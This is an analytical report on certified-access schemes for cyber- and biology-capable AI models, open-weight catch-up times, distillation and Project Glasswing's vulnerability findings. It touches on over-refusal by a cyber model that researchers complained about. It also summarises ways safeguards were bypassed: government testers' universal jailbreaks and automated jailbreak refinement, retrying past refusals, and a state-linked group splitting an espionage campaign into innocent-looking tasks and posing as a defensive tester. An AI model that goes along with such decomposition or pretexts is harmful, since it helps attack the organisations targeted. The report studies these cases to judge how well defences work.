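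Blue removed the external filters in August, but the model itself had been trained to refuse these requests and kept refusing them. The test shows that certification has little effect if the developer relaxes only one of two safeguards that block the same request. It covered only advanced attack work, so Blue may still be useful for ordinary defence. The previous cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed just 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

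In August OpenAI said that both Blue and Red were open to approved individuals. By November an individual applying for Blue had to be at least 18, have a paid plan and own a compatible hardware key before starting the identity check. OpenAI now reserves Red for organisations, though some individuals have access as an exception.

Blue certification also reduces refusals only on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Anthropic gives even its lowest tier the latest Mythos model, with tighter limits on the work. An independent researcher can therefore get relaxed safeguards on a more capable model from Anthropic than from OpenAI, provided the work is defensive.

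Organisations go through more steps. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a "Know Your Business" check by Persona, followed by OpenAI's own review of whether the organisation is eligible and suitable. Red requires separate approval, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. After approval, the relaxed safeguards stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular users or projects. People using OpenAI's programming tool Codex through a ChatGPT account also have to switch them on before making a request. The extra step is inconvenient, but it keeps a certified company's routine work under the normal safeguards.

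Automated checks can also fail without anyone stealing or forging anything. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts it affected, and asked their owners to reapply.

OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak members use their access to serve customers, and refers members who want to do so to a separate partner programme. It has allowed companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks to build the models into security products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

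### Stolen accounts

A password does little to protect a certified account, since a fake login page can trick the owner into entering it. A hardware key holds a secret that never leaves the device and uses it to answer a challenge from the real website, so a fake page gets nothing it can reuse. OpenAI accepts only keys whose secret can't be copied to another device, and it requires proof of each key's model when a member registers it. A member who removes the key can lose access and then has to verify their identity again.

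Automated access is harder to protect than access by a person. A security team may have a program that sends the model thousands of requests overnight, when nobody is there to touch a key. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that requiring the key for each request would make such automation impractical. But if some requests don't need the key, an attacker can wait until the user has logged in and then steal the temporary credential that keeps the session open.

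The companies limit this risk by making credentials expire quickly or work only from certain places. Anthropic has required Defense members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use such keys at all. It recommends a system in which the customer's cloud platform confirms each program's identity and the program receives a short-lived credential. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses that the customer has listed, so a thief with a stolen key would also have to send requests from inside the customer's network.

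None of this stops an employee who has their own key and uses the company's network. OpenAI partly leaves that problem to the employer. Under the August terms for organisations, OpenAI holds the customer responsible for everything done with its approved credentials, requires immediate notice of suspected misuse, and can suspend access without a refund. The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over a use that broke the terms. These terms give a company good reason to watch its staff, but may also make it hesitate to report them.

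### GPT-Rosalind and certification in biology

Certification in cybersecurity doesn't carry over to biology. Anthropic's programme leaves its biology safeguards in place at every tier, and OpenAI runs separate schemes for the life sciences.

The most restricted of these covers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biological research and drug discovery. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it launched in April for approved companies in the United States, including the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, and became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September. In one test the model predicted the function of unpublished RNA sequences, and the best of its ten attempts beat more than 95% of past scores from human experts. This ability would help a gene-therapy company, but OpenAI has an obvious reason not to offer it to anonymous users.

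GPT-Rosalind has two tiers, Discovery and Research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes Discovery as suited to everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for work at the frontier of biology and includes the newer GPT-6 model. Organisations must pass a harder review to use Research, but OpenAI then monitors them less strictly than Discovery users. This makes sense if the review is reliable, but a mistake in the review would take longer to notice.

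An organisation gets access to OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind in stages. An authorised member applies, verifies the organisation and describes the research. After OpenAI's review, an owner or administrator accepts the terms and activates the model, and the organisation then chooses which of its members can use it. Academic labs at American universities apply separately, through their lead scientist, and a lab's approval doesn't extend to other departments. Approval covers internal research only, so a company can't build the model into a product for its customers.

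OpenAI mainly assesses the institution. During the preview, it used its *Request access* form to ask for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, a process for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person accountable for safety. Wybitul's scheme would instead have matched credentials to categories of knowledge. OpenAI's approach is simpler to run because OpenAI doesn't have to decide which certificate fits which question, but a vetted institution may employ hundreds of people with very different training.

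A third scheme relaxes the limits on OpenAI's general models for work such as vaccine development and public health. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* also restricts it to organisations and requires the research to fit the institution's mission. Individuals can get the lower cybersecurity tiers from both companies, but neither of OpenAI's biology schemes accepts scientists working alone. One likely reason is that many valuable security researchers are independent, while most serious biology is done in institutions that already supervise it.

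The biology terms also set more requirements for dealing with insiders. The institution promises to review regularly who has access, run background checks where appropriate, and separate sensitive duties so that, for example, the person who approves users isn't also the one who checks what they do. It must also appoint someone to watch for insider threats and report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. That deadline applies only once the institution suspects something, and misuse by a virologist with a legitimate project may not look suspicious, because virologists have many ordinary reasons to ask about dangerous viruses.

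## How long do restrictions last once similar models can be copied or downloaded?

Anthropic and OpenAI can vet the users of their strongest models because everyone has to reach those models through the companies' servers. Open-weight models can be downloaded without applying to anyone, so a certification scheme keeps a capability from criminals only until someone publishes an open-weight model that has it too. By most measurements in 2026, that takes three to seven months.

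### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor its use, improve its safeguards or withdraw it, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pointed out in July 2026. After the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic could suspend the model and add a classifier. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a corrected version, but attackers would keep the copy they had.

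A person running the weights can leave out any blocking classifier and fine-tune the refusals away, though data filtering is harder to undo. Attackers often don't need to take either step. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

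Honest users also value this independence from the developer. A company can run an open-weight model without sending its data to a supplier, adapt it to a narrow task, and know that nobody will change or withdraw it. AISI also needs access to weights for some of its safety research.

### Gating one model when others are open

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available". They have in mind a skilled criminal who wants money and is short of labour. An AI agent, a model that plans and carries out many steps on its own, lets the criminal attack thousands of small, neglected systems and profit even if nearly every attempt fails. A cheap model without restrictions may be good enough for this, in which case restricting access to a stronger one changes little.

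Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build strong hacking agents, confine them to audited test networks cut off from the internet, and use the results to train other agents that only detect and repair flaws. They don't conclude that developers should hand out the hacking agents, and they even suggest reserving the deepest attack capabilities for authorised users. But they object to relying on such controls when attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

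Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a security newsletter from June 2026, made a similar case against restricting Anthropic's model. Tests the following month suggested that the argument was premature. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish, with the strongest American models. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest models reached 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The strongest models turned about 20 of them into exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 managed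 none.

Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, about five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for vetted users in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by December the model had done about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither completed the hardest network.

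### Measuring the gap

AISI answers the objection by saying that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. Several groups have tried to measure that time. The research group Epoch AI compared the models' general ability in May, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did so in December. AISI measured the gap in cybersecurity in July, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Epoch's figure for October.

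| Date | Ability | Best open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 on short tasks, 7 on simulated networks |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

Raschka's comparison on 3 December used an index that scores models from different years on one scale. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model on public sale to score that high, had done so 93 days before the comparison. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 368.

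Epoch's cybersecurity figure comes from a version of its general index that focuses on hacking tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The gap between those months and October is six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

The October and December figures differ partly because nobody could download Kimi K3.1 Pro when Epoch made its comparison. A model can also be further behind in one field than in another. When Kimi K3's weights came out, it was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but that same month it produced no full exploits for the Chrome flaws.

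Moonshot also deliberately limited the cyber skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing security-related data from two stages of training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On Moonshot's own test of writing exploits for recently disclosed flaws, the published model solved 81.0% of tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data. The removal weakened the model, but one that solves about four in five of these tasks is still very useful to an attacker.

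The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, either deliberately or because its questions ended up in the training data, so a short gap on public tests may exaggerate how well an open-weight model would handle an unfamiliar task. AISI also found a wider gap on its long simulated attacks than on short tasks, though it treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

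People who want to run a model on a home computer have to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best models within a year.

### What defenders can do with the time

Suppose a body of software contains 1,000 flaws that a strong model could find, and defenders with early access to that model fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. (The rate is invented.) After one month 900 flaws remain, after two months 810, and after three months 729, so the defenders have fixed 27%. The share fixed after t months is

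1 − 0.9<sup>t</sup>

which comes to 52% after seven months. By this reckoning, the difference between the general gap and the cybersecurity gap is worth about a quarter of all the flaws.

A fix protects people only once they have installed it. If installation takes a month, the shares drop to 19% after three months and 47% after seven. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users and built working exploits for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

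Early access also doesn't help defenders who can't keep up with what the model finds. In October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described an exponential rise in vulnerabilities and cited a news report that emergency responders were under strain. If maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, the benefit of a longer delay is limited by how fast they can work through them.

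A delay of a few months probably helps less in biology than in cybersecurity, because preparing can mean developing a vaccine rather than changing some code. AISI also cautions against applying its cyber results to other capabilities.

Open-weight models are often cheaper to use than restricted ones, so restrictions may not even make attacks more expensive. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker whom Anthropic turns away may therefore pay less per attempt by switching to one of the other two.

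But the attacker may need more attempts. Kimi K3 completed the same network once in ten tries, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times, according to UK AISI and CAISI. At those rates, an attacker using Kimi K3 would need about ten tries for each success instead of one or two. Failed tries had no consequences in the test, but in a real company any of them could set off an alarm. So restrictions probably protect well-monitored companies more than the neglected systems that worry Zhuo and colleagues.

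### Theft and independent development

A thief who copies a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on an external hard drive. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about six hours. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take about 26 days, which would give its security staff more time to notice.

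An intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself, so other attackers would gain nothing. But if a thief posted the files online, as happened with Meta's Llama, the effect would be the same as an open release.

A rival can also develop the capability without stealing anything. Maier writes that Moonshot found its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as the company scaled up later training, though it had not set out to build a hacking model. Moonshot traced this to security material mixed in with its general training data and programming tasks. Any company that trains a strong programming model on similar material may produce a model with similar skills, whatever Anthropic or OpenAI decide about access to their own models.

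### Distillation

A company can distill a stronger model without access to its weights or training data. The company sends many questions through the stronger model's hosted interface, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the questions are programming tasks, the company can run the answers and keep only those that work.

The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

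People disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to the same November report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*

The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own changes to the model's architecture. 佘 also argues that Chinese models don't owe everything to copying, because Moonshot improved on Kimi K3 after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. Neither point rules out distillation, since a company can train a better architecture on a rival's answers and can keep using answers it collected before the defences were strengthened.

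If distillation matters as much as the US official believes, classifiers that block answers also slow the spread of the capabilities they cover, because a model can't learn from answers the stronger model never gave. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible cause of Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. That would fit a model that lags further behind in a restricted subject than in general ability, but a shortage of security material in Moonshot's own training data would produce the same pattern.

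### Releasing weights in tiers

Since nobody can reverse the publication of weights, a developer could move towards publication in steps and look for problems along the way. Zhuo and colleagues propose that evaluators score each version of a hacking agent on standard tests, and that the score determine where and how the agent may run. The most capable versions would stay inside isolated test networks, and the public would get only agents built for defence.

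A similar scheme for open-weight models could begin with a hosted service, continue with copies for vetted institutions, and end with a public download. OpenAI released GPT-2 in roughly this way. The safety tests would mean little unless testers first fine-tuned away the model's refusals, as any later user could, and measured what it can do without them. Giving copies to institutions also adds risk, because the weights could leak from any of them.

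Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own interface in late October and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That left outsiders less than two weeks to test the model before the weights were due.

Moonshot said it didn't want open weights to push the limit of cyber capability further, Maier reports. It justified publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro on the grounds that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But members of the public could use Fable 5 only with classifiers that blocked exploit writing, so a somewhat less capable open-weight model without classifiers can give them more help with an attack. Allowing any open-weight model that trails the closed ones also lets the permitted level of capability rise as fast as closed models improve, however dangerous it becomes.

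AISI thinks no current approach can guarantee that an open-weight release is safe, though it expects combinations of measures to reduce the risk.

### The American case for openness

In July 2024, before open-weight models had skills like these, the US government published an influential case for leaving them unrestricted. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), argued that open weights let smaller companies and researchers build on strong models, spread control of the market among more firms, and let users keep their data private. NTIA considered how much risk open weights added to that already posed by closed models and other technologies, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government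 to keep monitoring the risks and be ready to act.

The gap between open and closed models was no wider then. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in the same month, and Raschka puts it 71 days behind the best closed model. But a lag of two or three months matters more now, because both open and closed models can do much more damage.

President Biden had requested the NTIA report in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, supported openness more strongly than the report did. It called on the government to encourage open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to publish weights. The government has nevertheless kept testing foreign open-weight models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed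 American models.

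## Do access controls reduce misuse in practice?

A criminal whom Anthropic turns away can download another model, such as GLM-5.2, so the number of requests a developer refuses is a poor measure of the harm it prevents. A good test would compare harm, such as break-ins or stolen money, with and without the control, and would track attackers who switched to another tool.

Suppose 1,000 criminals use a hosted model and each breaks into two companies a month, for a total of 2,000 break-ins. The developer introduces identity checks that shut out 900 of them, and its logs show a 90% fall in misuse. But 600 of the 900 switch to an open-weight model and manage one break-in a month with it, while the other 300 give up. The new total is 100 × 2 + 600 × 1 = 800, so the checks reduced harm by 60%. If the open-weight model had been just as good and nobody had given up, harm would not have fallen at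 all, and the developer's logs would look exactly the same. (These numbers are invented.)

No published study appears to have measured whether any access control on AI reduces misuse. Victims rarely know which tool an attacker used, and each developer sees only its own service. A developer also can't run a randomized trial that gives half of its suspected criminals an unrestricted model. It could tighten a control in some countries before others and let outside investigators compare the rates of attack, but attackers can hide which country they are in. Anthropic created a rough natural experiment when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but the models had been available for only a few weeks and were back by 1 July.

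### Tests of blocking

Developers and governments have mostly tested whether a control stops the requests it is meant to stop. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a cyber benchmark. Without certification, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

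The tiers therefore do roughly what Anthropic's rules promise, at least when nobody is trying to get around them.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers at the two government institutes found weaknesses in several versions of the company's classifiers, before and after release. They developed more than one universal jailbreak, and one of these led Anthropic to redesign the safeguard instead of patching it. They also built a system that automatically improved a weak jailbreak until it worked.

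The testers had help that a criminal would lack, including models with no safeguards, internal documentation and live classifier scores. Their success shows that a developer's own testing can miss serious holes, but not how often real attackers get through. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough to release a model like Mythos to the public, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It put Fable 5 on sale the same month, and the jailbreak that led to the model's suspension followed within weeks.

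Figures on wrongly blocked requests are scarce, but Anthropic published some in early 2025 for a classifier that covered questions about weapons. In a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifier and 4.4% succeeded with it. On a sample of ordinary traffic, the classifier raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests.

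Fable 5's classifiers were broader. At launch they flagged fewer than 5% of sessions, so the share flagged wrongly was also below 5%. A session can contain many requests, so that figure can't be compared directly with the one from 2025. Both figures are averages over customers who mostly never ask about viruses or exploits. The CyScenarioBench result is more relevant to a security team without certification, which would have had all 50 tasks blocked. Anthropic said in October that it was still working to reduce false positives for people trying to write secure code.

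### Misuse that developers caught

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected an espionage operation by a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. It used a decomposition attack, splitting the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. It also told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company carrying out defensive tests, a claim Claude had no way to check. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them.

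OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. It judged that most of the people behind them used AI to speed up familiar methods, and that its models had not given them new ways to attack. If so, access controls had less harm to prevent, at least with the models of the time.

A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and sellers of commercial spyware. They used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model.

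That is what we would expect if the restrictions on the strongest models worked. But Fable was on sale for less than three of the nine months, and only vetted users had access to Mythos. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. The report can only include people Anthropic caught, so a careful attacker might have used Fable without being noticed.

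The cases show that attackers can do serious harm without the strongest models. One Russian state-linked group used Claude to research and register internet domains, set up the servers behind them and send phishing emails. The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in the group's plans and live operations, including government ministries, embassies and intelligence bodies. Such groups still had a capable tool in Opus if restrictions on Mythos pushed them towards it.

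Detection may also be getting harder. In a June 2026 review of a year of cyber misuse, Anthropic wrote that techniques that once set the most dangerous users apart were spreading to many others. It considered the software attackers build around a model to be a more durable sign of a dangerous user, especially software that lets the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input.

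None of these reports can show what a person does after a ban. Someone who loses an account can open another under a false name, buy a stolen one or download an open-weight model, and in each case the ban would look like a success to the developer.

### Leaks from approved users

The clearest case of a restricted model reaching outsiders is Meta's first Llama model. In February 2023, Meta offered its weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan.

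Hosted models don't leak in this way, because certified users receive only answers. Among Anthropic's strongest models, the nearest equivalent is the distillation case in the company's September report, but it may not have involved a failure of certification, since anybody can buy access to Fable.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing has produced the most detailed figures on any access control. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in little over a month. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities by July. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. Anthropic expected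 the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some of the partners had answered its survey.

The figure of 129,000 counts all the flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software without announcing it, so outsiders can't see how many of their flaws remain. But some partners have published results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6.

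Mozilla used both a restricted model and a public one on Firefox, which allows a rare comparison within the same organisation. The comparison is loose, because Mozilla may have searched longer or looked at different code the second time.

Anthropic publishes a running count for open-source software. The May figures include those that Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, copied from Anthropic's dashboard at the time. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

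| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws almost tripled. In those five months, maintainers received about 650 new reports a month and patched about 100 flaws a month. Some of the reports are false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them.

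People are the bottleneck at every step. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce each candidate vulnerability and judge its severity. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. In October it responded with a free scanning service that projects can join. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said the company was still limited by how many findings its staff and contractors could check.

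VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, interprets the same figures as a failure. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them since September. Cornelißen traces the disagreement to two different counts that Anthropic publishes. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, while the 629 are flaws for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. The 629 figure is the better measure of repairs. Anthropic also rarely updates the ledger. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that it was not updated between its launch in May and early September, so the count of 15 new fixes in two months may partly reflect late updates.

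VulnCheck's criticism of the reports' quality is harder to dismiss. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had published 34 of the reports they received from Anthropic's scanner. They rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers who get hundreds of reports marked urgent have trouble finding the ones that need urgent attention.

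Many organisations also leave known flaws unrepaired. The US government lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, reports that the telecoms company Verizon found organisations had completely fixed only about a quarter of the listed flaws detected in their systems. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, had predicted this problem when Glasswing began. He told Fortune (2026) that finding flaws was never the difficulty: "We actually have a pile of them that we just don’t fix."

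In October Anthropic conceded much the same, writing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### Benefit to defenders and harm prevented

Even if maintainers had fixed every flaw, that would mainly have shown that Mythos is useful to defenders. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, the same partners could have found the same flaws, and thousands of other defenders could have helped. The restriction helped only if it kept attackers from using Mythos during the repairs. Its value is the number of attacks it prevented in that time, which nobody has counted.

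In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its Claude Security product, customers also used it with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over 20 times the number of open-source patches in the May count. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies repairing their own code without waiting for volunteers. For many organisations, having enough people to make repairs may therefore matter more than access to the strongest model.

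VulnCheck had linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic by November and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity infers from this that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. It could equally mean that defenders fixed them in time. Attackers never use most published flaws, so a low number of exploited flaws is hard to interpret without comparing it to the number for similar flaws that nobody found early.

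The timing gives a rougher idea of how much the head start helped. It ended on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Two days earlier, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, 4,458 of them, still had no known patch. Anthropic keeps the details secret until a disclosure deadline passes, so an attacker with the new model would still have to find the flaws independently.

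### Blurred GPS signals

Governments have offered the public deliberately weakened versions of a technology before, in programmes that have since ended. From 1990, the US military degraded the civilian signal of its satellite navigation system, GPS, under a policy called Selective Availability. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive from several satellites, so the military added small, changing errors to the satellites' timing. Its published standard for civilians was a horizontal error of no more than 100 metres, 95% of the time. US and allied forces had receivers with cryptographic keys that removed the added errors, and their standard was about 22 metres.

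Civilians found a way to correct the deliberate error without the keys. Receivers in the same area have almost the same error, so one at a known position can measure it and broadcast a correction to the others by radio. The US Coast Guard built a network of such stations for shipping, with an accuracy of 10 metres or better, even though another part of the government had introduced the error.

The US military sometimes had to lift its restriction on the civilian GPS signal because its own soldiers relied on that signal. During the 1990–91 Gulf crisis, it stopped degrading the signal because it had too few military receivers and many soldiers carried civilian ones.

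President Clinton ended Selective Availability on 1 May 2000 and said civilian receivers would become up to ten times more accurate. By then the military had shown that it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region without degrading it elsewhere. Civilian receivers improved overnight without modification, and the policy left no lasting technical damage. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature.

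GPS resembles a hosted AI model in that one operator controls the service, can change it for everybody at once and gives trusted users access to the full version. Outside information can also get around the restrictions on both. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model answered well once someone gave it the missing biology papers, much as a GPS receiver with a blurred signal worked well with a correction from outside.

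Restricting AI models differs from degrading GPS in how finely the operator can set the restriction. The military could set GPS's position error to 100 metres because the error is a single quantity. A developer can't adjust a model's ability in virology or hacking this way, and a model that is worse at writing exploits may be just as good at finding flaws. GPS also had only one real competitor, a Russian system that fell into disrepair in the 1990s, while the best AI models have several competitors within months.

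### Resolution limits on satellite images

The US government licenses American companies that photograph the Earth from space, and has used these licences to limit how detailed the images they sell can be. For years the limit was 0.5 metres, so each dot in the image covered a square of ground half a metre wide. The GeoEye-1 satellite, launched in 2008, could record details of 0.41 metres. The US government received those images, while other customers got a version reduced to 0.5 metres.

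At a resolution of 0.5 metres, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 32 pixels. At 0.25 metres it would cover about 130, enough to make out much more of its shape.

In June 2014 the Commerce Department agreed to lower the limit to 0.25 metres, after the American company DigitalGlobe had argued that it was losing ground to foreign competitors. The new limit took effect in early 2015, once the company's latest satellite was in service.

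In 1996 Congress set a stricter rule for Israel, barring American companies from selling satellite images of it that were more detailed than those available from foreign commercial suppliers. Regulators set the limit at 2 metres per pixel, at which a car covers about two pixels. The European company Airbus sold images of the area at 0.5 metres from 2012, but the American limit stayed at 2 metres until 2020, when regulators changed it to 0.4. During those years, archaeologists and others had poorer American images of Israeli and Palestinian sites than of sites in neighbouring countries. A restriction can evidently outlast its purpose by years if nobody has to check whether the restricted material is available elsewhere.

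Under rules from 2020, the government now puts each satellite system it licenses in one of three tiers, according to whether others already sell similar images. A system that produces nothing new faces the fewest conditions. Anthropic followed similar reasoning in July 2026, when it aimed to block Fable 5 only from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find.

The resolution of satellite images is far easier to compare than AI capability, though. A regulator can measure how much ground one pixel covers, while two tests of the same AI model can differ by months in where they place it relative to its rivals. Launching a satellite also takes years and a lot of money, so governments had time to see competitors coming. And a buyer can't sharpen a blurred image much, whereas someone with a reduced model's weights can train it further.

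### Export-grade encryption

During the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, so software companies sold two versions of the same product. Americans and Canadians could get the Netscape web browser with 128-bit keys, while most foreign customers got 40-bit "export-grade" keys. The government later allowed some foreign banks to use the full version.

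Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values, and a computer that tried a million a second would get through all of them in under 13 days. The same computer would need about 10<sup>25</sup> years for a 128-bit key. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by Netscape's export version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

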